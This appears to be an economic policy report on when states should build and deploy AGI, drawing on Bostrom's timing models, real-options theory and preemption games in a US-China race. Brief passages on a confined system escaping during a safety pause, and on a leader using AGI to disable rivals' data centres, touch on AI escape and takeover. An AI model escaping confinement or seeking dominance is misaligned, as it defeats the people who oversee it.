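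In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. With it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years of life. If launching has a chance *x* of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below 97%. If the system added only 20 years to a life, the limit would be 33%.

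He then lets safety work reduce the risk over time. Write *s* for the continuous rate at which the risk falls, *m*₀ for the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ for the chance afterwards (1/1,400). Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

*P\** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*)

The falling-price rule also applies here, with the risk of catastrophe in place of the price. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, it is best to wait until the risk falls to 18.6%. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20% and more than nine years if it starts at 50%. As with prices, the wait is longest at intermediate rates of progress.

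A fuller version discounts the future at 3% a year, makes life after the launch twice as good, and gives people some aversion to gambling with their lives. Its best delays include these:

| Yearly cut in risk from safety work | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
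| 10% | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

In the 10% row, a world where the risk starts at 20% or more launches with roughly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. The arithmetic is sound, so readers who find that intolerable probably reject one of the premises.

The paper's best-known advice comes from a version where the speed of safety work changes. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its precursors, and Bostrom assumes that this work reduces the risk by 5% or 10% a year. Once they have the system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

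The risk falls by roughly half in the first 16 months with the finished system. At 5% a year, the same reduction would take nearly 13 years. For a system available today, the best pause is about four months if the risk starts at 5%, and 16 months if it starts at 20%. If AGI would otherwise be ten years away and the planner could speed it up, then at a 20% risk the best plan is to build it immediately, pause 16 months and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the planner should build the system quickly and then pause before launching it.

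Many of the best pauses last exactly as long as one of the assumed phases, because safety progress slows at that point. The figures of four months and 16 months are therefore as much assumptions as results, and no one has measured how quickly safety would improve once an AGI exists. The more general finding, that a month spent studying the real system is worth more than a month spent before it exists, depends only on the assumption that safety work goes faster once there is a system to test.

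### Why the two models disagree

Much of the disagreement is about whose lives count. Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want, apart from longer and better lives for themselves. Haggstrom argues that few people would accept even a 1% chance of universal death in exchange for living to 1,000, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of humanity. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic adds that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another commenter defends Bostrom's focus, citing falling birth rates as a sign that people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view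 on its own and was isolating one part of a more complicated ethics.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers the timing question for humanity as a whole, where the only downside of delay is the chance that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1% a year and safety work cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, the formula gives an acceptable risk at launch of about 0.9%. If the AI risk starts at 20%, the world should then wait 29 years instead of eight months, provided that safety work keeps cutting the risk at the same rate. Binder was surprised that risks of even a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would accept more.

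Bostrom's model seems to overstate the harm of a short delay, even on the person-affecting view. It uses a 2.5% yearly chance of dying, which is one divided by 40 years. The real rate is much lower, about 0.75% (170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year), because most people alive are young. If the model used the real death rate, rising slowly as today's population ages, the acceptable risk in the 10% case would fall from 18.6% to about 7%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% would grow from eight months to nine or ten years. This correction applies to the model without discounting and matters less where safety improves quickly, but it is large enough to undermine the impression that only extreme pessimism justifies long waits.

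The two papers also disagree about what waiting achieves. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner learns over time whether the technology is dangerous, but can't make it safer. At their starting values, the estimated probability that it is dangerous falls by about 4% a year. In Bostrom's main models, waiting makes the system safer, and safety improves fastest once the system exists. A long delay before building AGI does little good if only work on the finished system can reduce the danger, but if the danger shows up in weaker systems, a state can learn about it before it builds anything.

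Acemoglu and Lensman's planner loses only output by holding back adoption. Bostrom warns that a pause could also go wrong, for example by coming too early and discrediting later pauses, exempting military projects, or becoming a permanent ban. He finds it most attractive for the leading developer to pause and use up some of its lead, since this needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up.

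### Spending early and deploying late

Suppose the loss from a catastrophe would be twice the value of a successful AGI, and a system deployed on the day it is finished has a 20% chance of causing one. Before the system exists, outside research cuts this risk by 5% a year. Once it exists, a 16-month pause cuts the risk by about half, as Bostrom assumes. The programme costs $250 billion today, and its price falls at the 100% rate used earlier. The state discounts at 5% and has no rival. The table gives each plan's value today for two sizes of prize.

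| Plan | Prize worth $2 trillion | Prize worth $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Build now, deploy at once | $0.55 trillion | $11.8 trillion |
| Build in a year, deploy at once | $0.73 trillion | $12.2 trillion |
| Build now, pause 16 months | $1.04 trillion | $19.1 trillion |
| Build in a year, pause 16 months | $1.17 trillion | $18.7 trillion |

The pause is worth having in every case. It adds over 50% to the plan's value, because halving the chance of catastrophe is worth more than the 16 months of benefits lost. Whether to build now or next year depends on the size of the prize. At $2 trillion, the falling price is a reason to wait, as it was for the lone state earlier. Above about $10 trillion, a year of benefits is worth more than the saving from waiting, so the state should build now and still pause. A government can consistently want to spend early and deploy late, but only if it thinks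 the prize is very large or the price won't fall much.

The calculation assumes that a confined system is harmless. If someone could steal it or it could escape during the pause, the state would be taking a risk merely by holding it. With these numbers, the pause stops being worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe during those 16 months exceeds about 9%. Confinement is also hard to define, since researchers have to run the system to study it. The rapid safety progress Bostrom describes depends on letting the system help with the research, which already counts as using it.

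### Could a government hold back a system it had paid for?

The Manhattan Project is the obvious precedent for whether a state would hold back a system it had built, and it is not encouraging. The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima 21 days later. The country was at war and had built the bomb to use it, so the case is better evidence about governments in wartime than about governments in general.

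Some civilian projects have stopped at the last step. Austria finished a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf but never switched it on, because voters narrowly rejected it in a 1978 referendum. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and ran only low-power tests before closing in 1989, after the state and county governments refused to accept its evacuation plan. In both cases, someone other than the builder could block the plant. But neither plant opened later, which is closer to the permanent ban that Bostrom fears than to a pause.

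A state would be under pressure both to deploy and to wait. With a prize worth $30 trillion, officials would have to explain why a finished system that could cure diseases was sitting idle at a cost of more than $1 trillion a year. Any rival that might deploy first would add to the pressure to deploy. Bostrom also describes the opposite danger, in which officials decide "not today" every year and never deploy, perhaps because they are healthy enough to prefer waiting.

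A date fixed in advance would not handle either problem well. In another of Bostrom's models, a planner who doesn't know how risky the system is tests it repeatedly during the pause, launching sooner if it passes and later if it fails. This gives a higher expected value than any fixed delay. But the tests in the model cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, and he notes that they are useful only if decision-makers let the results change their plans. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, argues that governments should build the capacity to govern it now, because they risk making bad rules if they act too early and may have nothing left to govern if they act too late.

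The case for funding test facilities, secure buildings and inspectors depends less on the size of the prize than the case for the rest of an early programme. They cost little next to $250 billion and would be useful even if a private lab built AGI first. A legislature could also separate the money to build the system from permission to deploy it, and let an agency that does not run the programme grant that permission. This would cost almost nothing before the system exists and would be much harder to arrange afterwards.

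## Preemption: what a rival does to the value of waiting

A state with no rival can wait for the price of AGI to fall because the benefits will still be available later, but a state that has one risks the rival building AGI first while it waits. Economists use "preemption" to mean investing earlier than one would alone to stop a rival from being first. The leader is the state that invests first, and the follower is the one that invests second.

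Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, worked out how much earlier the leader enters. In their model, two identical firms can each adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. Each firm sees immediately when the other adopts, and neither can commit in advance to an adoption date. Replacing the firms with states and the technology with AGI gives a race version of the running example.

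### A race for the whole prize

Suppose the programme costs $250 billion today, its price falls at the 100% rate, and its benefits are worth $2,000 billion. A lone state waits about 12 months, until the price is $95 billion. Now suppose a second state faces the same costs, and whichever state builds first gets all the benefits.

If both states planned to wait until the price fell to $95 billion, either could build a day earlier, pay almost the same and take the whole prize. The other state would foresee this and plan to build a day before that. Each step back raises the price a little, but building first is better than losing as long as it brings any gain. The undercutting stops only where the price is $2,000 billion and the leader gains nothing. At the assumed rate of decline, the price passed that level about two years ago, three years before a lone state would choose to build.

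The NPV rule also approves the programme at that point. The rule was wrong for a lone investor, but in a race for the whole prize it gives the date at which the leader invests and only breaks even. At that date, the lone state's plan to wait for $95 billion would have been worth about $1,640 billion. The race destroys all of that value, because the leader pays as much for the system as it is worth.

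Economists call this kind of gain a rent, and they call Fudenberg and Tirole's result rent equalisation. The leader enters when leading and following are worth the same, so neither state does better than the other. In this example both end up with zero.

### When coming second is worth something

The race depends on the gap between the value of leading and the value of following, so a better second place slows it down. Suppose following is worth $1,000 billion, net of the follower's spending. At a price of $2,000 billion, a state would now much rather be second. Leading is worth as much as following only when the price has fallen to $1,000 billion, eight months later. Both states then come out $1,000 billion ahead.

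*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has a formula for a race in which the total prize is fixed and the follower gets a share *S* of it. If success is certain, the leader enters when the price falls to (1 − 2*S*) times the prize. With a prize of $2,000 billion and a follower's share of a quarter, the leader again enters at $1,000 billion. If the follower's share is one half, a state gains nothing by being first, so there is no race.

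The follower could also lose by coming second, for instance if the leader used its system to threaten the follower. If following meant a loss of $500 billion, the leader would enter at a price of $2,500 billion, and both states would end up $500 billion worse off than if neither had built. *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting* (Huisman and Kort, 1999) finds the same possibility for firms, whose best choice can be to invest even though the project's net present value is negative. Defence ministries usually argue from the loss they would suffer in second place, the case that would justify the largest overpayment.

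In Fudenberg and Tirole's full model, the follower also builds, later and at a lower price. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) sets out the comparison each player makes at every date. To apply it here, suppose that a state with the only AGI gets $100 billion a year, and that each state gets $50 billion a year once both have one. By the lone investor's rule, the follower should build when the price reaches 50 / 1.05 = $48 billion, in 20 months. Until then, the leader has the only AGI. The table gives each state's value in billions of dollars, measured on the day the leader builds.

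| Leader builds | Price | Value of leading | Value of following | Value to each if both build that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 250 | 830 | 877 | 750 |
| In 5 months | 166 | 895 | 895 | 834 |
| In 12 months | 95 | 939 | 920 | 905 |
| In 20 months | 48 | 952 | 952 | 952 |

Each state would rather build second for the next five months and first after that, so one of them builds as soon as going first is worth as much as going second. The threat of preemption brings the first programme forward by nearly seven months here, compared with three years in the race for everything. If AGI brought each state $100 billion a year whether or not the other had it, the threat would have no effect, and both would build in 12 months.

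### Two states that are already late

In the race for the whole prize, the leader should have built two years ago, when the price was $2,000 billion, but no government did. The simplest explanation is that nobody could have bought AGI at any price. That sum is also about 6.6% of a year's American GDP, about eight times Apollo's share at its peak, so even a government that believed in the prize might have been unable to pay. The model leaves out this limit by assuming that each player can always afford its break-even price.

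If two states realized today that they were in a race, leading would already be worth more than following. Building alone would gain a state $1,750 billion, and staying out would gain it nothing. If states that finished together would split the prize, each would still gain $750 billion, so both would build at once. If competition between them would instead eliminate the prize, each would lose the $250 billion it spent, so each would want to build only if the other did not.

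Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, solve this case by letting each player invest with some probability. Call the values of leading, following and building together *L*, *F* and *M*. In the symmetric solution, each player invests with probability

*α* = (*L* − *F*) / (*L* − *M*)

and if neither does, they choose again immediately. Here *α* is 1,750 / 2,000, or 87.5%. The chance that both end up building is *α*/(2 − *α*), or 78%, and each state's expected gain is zero. In the example Huisman and colleagues give, the chance of this mistake is 28%.

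Other economists avoid the problem by assuming that a coin toss decides who leads. Huisman and colleagues doubt that two rivals could arrange that, because neither would accept second place without payment, and a leader that promised to pay could break its word once it had built. Steg found that their formula also holds for players who can move only at fixed dates, in the limit as the gaps between those dates shrink. Two legislatures that vote on budgets once a year are far from that limit, and a long gap between decisions gives both more opportunity to start before either has seen the other do so.

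### Uncertainty: when rivals race and when they hold back

A lone state would wait to start the $250 billion programme until the prize was worth $500 billion at a volatility of 20%, or $1,586 billion at 60%. In a pure race, the leader enters when the prize is worth $250 billion at either volatility. The option to wait is worthless there because a rival would enter first.

Economists disagree about whether this also holds for a group of firms that can expand step by step. In Steven Grenadier's 2002 model, the option to wait loses value as the number of competing firms grows, but it keeps some. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, object that his firms fix their plans at the start and never react to one another. If firms could react, any of them could invest a little sooner and take the others' growth. Back and Paulsen find an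 equilibrium with such reactions in which the option to wait has no value and every firm follows the simple NPV rule.

Rivalry can also have the opposite effect. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models two firms competing for one patent, where paying for a research project doesn't guarantee getting the patent. An active project succeeds at random, at a constant rate, and the first firm to succeed wins the patent. If the leader has not succeeded by the time the follower starts, the two firms have equal chances from then on. The value of the patent moves up and down like a share price.

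The table uses Weeds's formulas to show how much the prize must be worth before each of two states starts its own $250 billion programme. I assume that an active programme succeeds at a rate of 20% a year, and so takes five years on average, that the interest rate is 4%, and that the value of the prize has no trend.

| Volatility | Lone state | Leader in a race | Follower in a race | Both holding back, then starting together |
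|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $600 billion | $315 billion | $733 billion | Not stable |
| 60% | $1,903 billion | $466 billion | $1,275 billion | $3,488 billion |

At a volatility of 20%, the leader starts when the prize is worth barely more than $300 billion, the value at which a lone programme would break even. An agreement to hold back would fail because each state would gain by breaking it. At 60%, the states may still race, but there is another stable outcome in which neither starts until the prize is worth $3,488 billion, almost twice the trigger for a lone state. With these numbers, mutual restraint becomes possible at a volatility a little above 40%.

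Both states can hold back because starting first gains a state less than it seems to. Once the leader starts, the follower may lose the prize by waiting, so it starts sooner than it otherwise would. The leader therefore gets only a short head start before the contest becomes even. When the prize is volatile, the option to wait is worth more than that head start. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack for most of the race, until one breaks away and they all sprint. The sprint is wasteful, since at 20% volatility a planner running both countries' programmes would start the first at a prize of about $600 billion and the second only at $4,400 billion.

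Huisman and Kort's 1999 paper finds a similar pattern. Firms preempt each other when uncertainty is low, and joint investment is the better outcome for both when it is high. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* reaches a stronger result for firms that can invest several times. When demand is highly volatile, the only equilibrium is for both firms to adopt together at the socially optimal date. In Weeds's model, however, racing remains an equilibrium at any volatility. Like Fudenberg and Tirole, she expects the players to settle on whichever outcome is better for both. Huisman and colleagues cite a proof that, in a similar game, holding back is also the safer choice for a player unsure what the other will do. Two governments that distrust each other could still end up racing, because a state that expects its rival to start does best by starting first.

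*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* wrongly describes mutual delay as Weeds's "sleeping patent" equilibrium. In *Sleeping Patents and Compulsory Licensing*, Weeds (1999) studied a single firm with no rival. Discovery takes an unpredictable time, so the firm may start its research before the product is worth selling. If it succeeds early, it leaves the patent unused until the market improves. A lone state that built AGI and then kept it confined would be in that position, whereas two states that have not started a programme are like the runners.

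How far the runners' case applies to AGI depends on whether Weeds is right to assume that a head start brings no lasting advantage. She points out that if a programme improves with experience, the leader stays ahead after the follower starts, which makes preemption more attractive. A shortage of skilled researchers would have the same effect, as presumably would a shortage of chips. If the follower learns from the leader's work, both have another reason to wait. AI has all of these features, but nobody has measured which matters most at the scale of a national programme.

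### Does a contest between the United States and China fit?

Preemption depends above all on a lasting gain from being first. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if this gain is small enough, both firms adopting late is also an equilibrium. The gain can even be negative. Huisman and colleagues describe firms that can invest only once while a better technology may arrive at any time. If it is likely to arrive soon enough, the follower earns more than the leader, and each firm wants the other to go first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which treats the US-China contest as a race, assumes the follower's share is about zero because AGI would let the first state dominate every domain. The whole race depends on that assumption, which is more plausible for military power than for medicine, where one country's cure does not make another's less valuable.

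Preemption also requires rivals to see each other's moves. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, note that Fudenberg and Tirole's firms know all the payoffs and observe entry immediately. In Jennifer Reinganum's earlier models, firms cannot see each other move. This has the same effect as each firm fixing its date at the start, so a firm gains nothing by moving early to deter the other. An American programme would be fairly visible, since Congress would have to vote for it and a project of the size discussed earlier would need several gigawatts of power. It is much less clear how soon Washington would notice a Chinese programme, and neither side could easily tell from outside whether a large data centre was close to AGI.

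A state that can't observe its rival may still have reason to hurry. If it believes there is a constant yearly chance that the rival will take the whole prize, it can add that chance to its discount rate, as with any option that can lapse. In the running example, a 4% chance means building in five months, when the price is $165 billion, and a chance above about 9% means building today. This is a milder reason to hurry than the full preemption game, which moves the build date earlier, to break-even, even if the rival has no plans yet.

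Preemption also works only if entry is final and the entrant can finish. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the leader has the technology on the day it pays. A national programme would take years, during which a rival could start later and overtake it, or Congress could cancel the money, so a $10 billion first stage would not preempt anyone. If there were only a 30% chance that AGI could be built, the leader in the race for everything would break even at a price of $600 billion instead of $2,000 billion, and would enter 14 months later. This condition is the hardest to assess because no outside evidence settles whether either government could finish.

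Rent equalisation also requires two rivals with similar costs. It is doubtful that there are only two, since several private labs are closer to AGI than any government programme. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that with three or more players, the values of leading and following are not generally equal. Similar costs would mean that neither country is far ahead, so that condition would fail if President Trump is right that the United States has "a very big lead".

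In a US-China contest, each side clearly fears coming second, but their moves are only partly visible to each other. It is an open question whether the gain would last, whether the rivals are equal and whether their programmes can finish. If any of these five conditions is missing, the race should start later than the break-even date.

### A state too far behind to preempt

When one rival has higher costs, the other only has to enter just before that rival would, rather than at its own break-even point. In the running example, a rival that is a year behind faces the price the leader faced a year ago, which is 2.7 times higher than the leader's price today. Each year of lead therefore lets the leader wait a year longer, up to the date it would choose if it were alone.

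| Rival is behind by | Leader enters at a price of | Best date for the leader | Leader's gain on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | $2,000 billion | 25 months ago | Nothing |
| 1 year | $736 billion | 13 months ago | $1,264 billion |
| 2 years | $271 billion | 1 month ago | $1,729 billion |
| 2.5 years | $164 billion | In 5 months | $1,836 billion |
| 3 years or more | $95 billion | In 12 months | $1,905 billion |

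If the leading state is ahead by just over two years or less, it should build now. If it is ahead by three years, it can wait for the price at which it would build if it had no rival. These figures assume that the winner takes the whole prize and that the lead stays constant, so a state that expected its lead to shrink would have to build sooner.

Much smaller gaps can be enough when the follower also earns something. In an example from Huisman and colleagues, two firms already sell in a market and can each pay to improve their product. The formulas imply that the firms hold back together when one firm's costs are up to about 12% higher than the other's. Between 12% and 22%, they race. Above 22%, the higher-cost firm does not want to lead, and the other chooses its date as though only it could invest. Greater uncertainty narrows the range in which they race. Pawlina and Kort (2006), in *Real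 Options in an Asymmetric Duopoly*, also found three kinds of outcome separated by critical differences in cost.

This example has two odd results that bear on policies meant to raise a rival's costs, such as export controls on chips. Within the racing range, the weaker firm gains when its own costs rise, because the stronger firm faces less of a threat and leaves the old market alone for longer. And when the difference in costs passes 12%, the stronger firm's value drops suddenly, because the two firms stop holding back and start to race. A policy meant to win a race could therefore start one by raising the rival's costs slightly, although a large enough increase would end the race.

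A lead protects a state only if its rivals can't jump ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions an arbitrarily small head start makes every rival give up. The result depends on whether a firm that is behind can take the lead, because a firm that can has a reason to keep competing. In AI, a state might jump ahead by finding a better training method or stealing a finished model, and either would be cheaper than matching the leader's chips.

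A state that is several years behind and has no such route should not enter a winner-takes-all race, since it would pay for a system and win nothing. If coming second has some value, the state should decide as a lone investor would, but count the follower's benefits instead of the leader's. If those benefits are $50 billion a year, it should build when its own price falls to $48 billion, which takes about 56 months for a state three years behind. Starting today in the hope of coming first would cost it about $5,000 billion, two and a half times the value of the whole prize.

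## What the follower gets: lasting lead or cheap catch-up

The follower's share, *S*, affects how early two rivals race and whether a state that has fallen behind should build at all. So far this report has assumed *S*. In practice, it depends on how long a lead lasts and whether the leader can use that time to shut the follower out permanently.

Suppose that it can't. As before, AGI brings $100 billion a year to a state that has it alone, and $50 billion a year to each state once both have it. The follower copies the system *T* years after the leader builds it, at almost no cost. Its share of the $2,000 billion prize is then ½e⁻ʳᵀ, and the leader enters when the price falls to (1 − 2*S*) times the prize. At a 5% discount rate, that gives these dates:

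| Lead lasts | Follower's share | Price at which the first state builds | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 49.2% | $48 billion or less | In 20 months or later |
| 7 months | 48.6% | $57 billion | In 18 months |
| 14 months | 47.2% | $113 billion | In 9 months |
| 3 years | 43.0% | $279 billion | 1 month ago |
| 10 years | 30.3% | $787 billion | 14 months ago |
| Forever | 0% | $2,000 billion | 25 months ago |

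A state with no rival would build in 12 months, and so would the leader in a race if its lead lasted about a year. If the lead is shorter, both states wait longer than they would alone, because whichever builds second can copy the first. If the lead lasts less than about six months, following is worth more than leading even when the cost has fallen to $48 billion, the price at which a state certain to go first would build. Each state then waits, hoping the other will pay, which economists call a war of attrition.

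A three-year lead is enough to support the case for the state starting now, even though the follower still gets 43% of the prize, because each month of sole possession is worth more than $8 billion.

### How a lead could become permanent

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early argument that second place is worth nothing. He expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to give its owner complete military dominance. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he also warned that China had a clear path to competing unless American labs became much harder to steal from.

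Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, oppose a race but set out what would have to be true for the winner to dominate. Capability would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement, and the system would have to defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. They apply these conditions to superintelligence and doubt that AGI would meet them, since a state might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from having it first. The case for a zero share for the follower therefore depends on AGI leading to something much stronger before the follower reaches AGI.

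AI that speeds up AI research could produce that leap. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that AI already accelerates the company's work but cannot yet design its own successor unaided. Three months later, the company's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was speeding up AI research.

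If AGI makes research five times as fast and the follower reaches AGI seven months after the leader, the leader will by then have made 35 months of progress at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too, so it stays seven months behind, or nearly three years at the old pace. The leader gains much from this only if it can use those seven months to do something with lasting effects, such as disabling the rival's data centres.

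The leader may also be able to deny the follower chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip performs about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, and the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia (Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic likewise calls computing power the most important ingredient in developing AI, and says that whether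 the democracies keep their lead in it depends on their own choices.

Chip controls lower the follower's share, but that is a weak argument for a national programme, because Washington can restrict exports without one. The controls' effect may not last either. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, but is much less sure after that.

### Why second place might be worth almost as much

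The cost of reaching a given AI capability falls every year, so a follower can reach it for less than the leader paid. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this the access effect. Training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same efficiency gains also let any given budget buy a better model, which they call the performance effect. Large investors therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, and everyone else reaches them later.

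Which effect matters more depends on what the AI is used for. Software that reads handwritten digits has been over 99% accurate for two decades, so the leader in that field has little to gain by spending more. Pilz and colleagues expect a lead to matter more in trading or litigation, where a slightly better model can take most of the winnings. Cyberwarfare is presumably more like trading and litigation, and medicine more like digit reading.

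Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leader's advantage shrinks even without a ceiling on performance. They start from an estimated scaling law for language models:

*L* = 1070 × *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7

Here *C* is the computation used in training and *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Each doubling of *C* lowers the loss by less than the one before. Better chips multiply every developer's effective computation by 1.4 a year, and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8. The leader also multiplies its budget by about 3.6 a year. The gap in loss between the leader and a developer whose budget never grows first widens and then narrows.

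At these rates, the gap is widest 3.3 years after the two had equal budgets. After ten years it is still 44% of its peak, although the leader is then spending over 300,000 times as much as the follower, and after twenty years it is 6%. That is slow for a government whose best dates for building differ by months. Someone who only runs models catches up much sooner, because the price of running a model of a given quality falls about ninefold a year.

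The scaling law also describes only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a fixed body of human text, and pretraining is a shrinking part of model development. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that their result holds for reinforcement learning, where models learn from trial and error, or for direct contests between models. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's computing will have fallen from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, and post-training's share will have risen from 5% to 55%.

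Findings also leak to followers. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other labs built their own within months, some with several times less computation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Followers can also distil the leader's models, which Epoch AI guesses cuts the computation they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that three US security agencies accused Chinese developers on 8 September 2026 of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Copying helps followers less than these examples suggest, because leaders copy them too.

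The best evidence on how long leads last comes from comparing release dates. Epoch AI keeps an index that combines many benchmarks, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, including those in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Both cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Comparison | Date | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
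| Chinese models behind American ones | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 behind the US model it matched overall | June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 behind the US model it matched in hacking | June 2026 | 4 months | CAISI |
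| GLM-5.3 behind Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch AI |

Other measures give very different results. Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). On a British and American government test of hacking ability in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Kimi K3 ranked third on general ability that month and ninth by mid-September. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to widen to as much as nine months as Washington closes off chip rental and American labs make distillation harder. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most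 cases, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

A lead of four to nine months falls in the upper rows of the table of leads, where the first state should wait at least as long as a state with no rivals. For three years Chinese developers have reached each American level within about a year, but they have never taken the lead. These gaps come from a market in which the leaders sell access to their models. If a national programme kept its AGI in a guarded building, rivals could not distil it, so its lead might last longer unless a rival stole the system. The gaps are also measured from public release dates, so they will understate the lead if American labs hold models back, as Anthropic has now begun to do.

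None of these models is AGI, either. A steady lag under today's conditions is good evidence against a permanent lead from chips or talent alone, but much weaker evidence against a lead that begins when AI takes over AI research.

### What a winner would have won

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would defeat every rival's nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival has a reason to attack the leader's data centres before the system is finished. The leader could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what it was building, but then they would not be racing. It could try to hide the project, but that would be hard because the project needs gigawatts of power. If rivals held back because they expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

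Theft creates a similar dilemma. If rivals can steal the system, they keep up with the leader, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack it. If the follower has a 50% chance of stealing the finished system, and would then share the benefits equally, *S* is a quarter, which halves the price at which the leader should enter.

Katzke and Futerman add that AI systems are hardest to control during a sudden leap in capability, because there would be little time to adapt methods that worked on weaker systems. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, so a state that raced to protect its democracy could lose that democracy even if it won the race.

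Governments have considered such attacks more often than they have made them. American officials studied a strike on China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, then let the first Chinese test go ahead. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Neither China nor Iraq could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, but the United States could, so *The Manhattan Trap* probably overstates the risk of a deliberate attack on American soil. Its argument is also weaker against someone who expects a large but not decisive advantage, for example in hacking or economic growth. That person can avoid the trap, but has to give up the claim that second place is worth nothing.

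Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these two payoffs, but the text makes the order clear.) A state should then hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will. The threshold is this low because racing alone yields only 2. If it yielded 9, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back.

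### Letting someone else go first

The follower also learns from the leader whether the project works at all. In 1994 Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale modelled investors who each have some private information about whether an investment is good and reveal it to the others by investing. Each therefore has a reason to wait and watch the others. Some invest early anyway, but investment can stop even when the investors' combined information would justify continuing.

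In 2000 Heidrun Hoppe extended Fudenberg and Tirole's race so that the second firm learns whether a technology is profitable by watching the first firm adopt it. The firms race to be first when the technology will probably succeed, and each waits for the other when it will probably fail.

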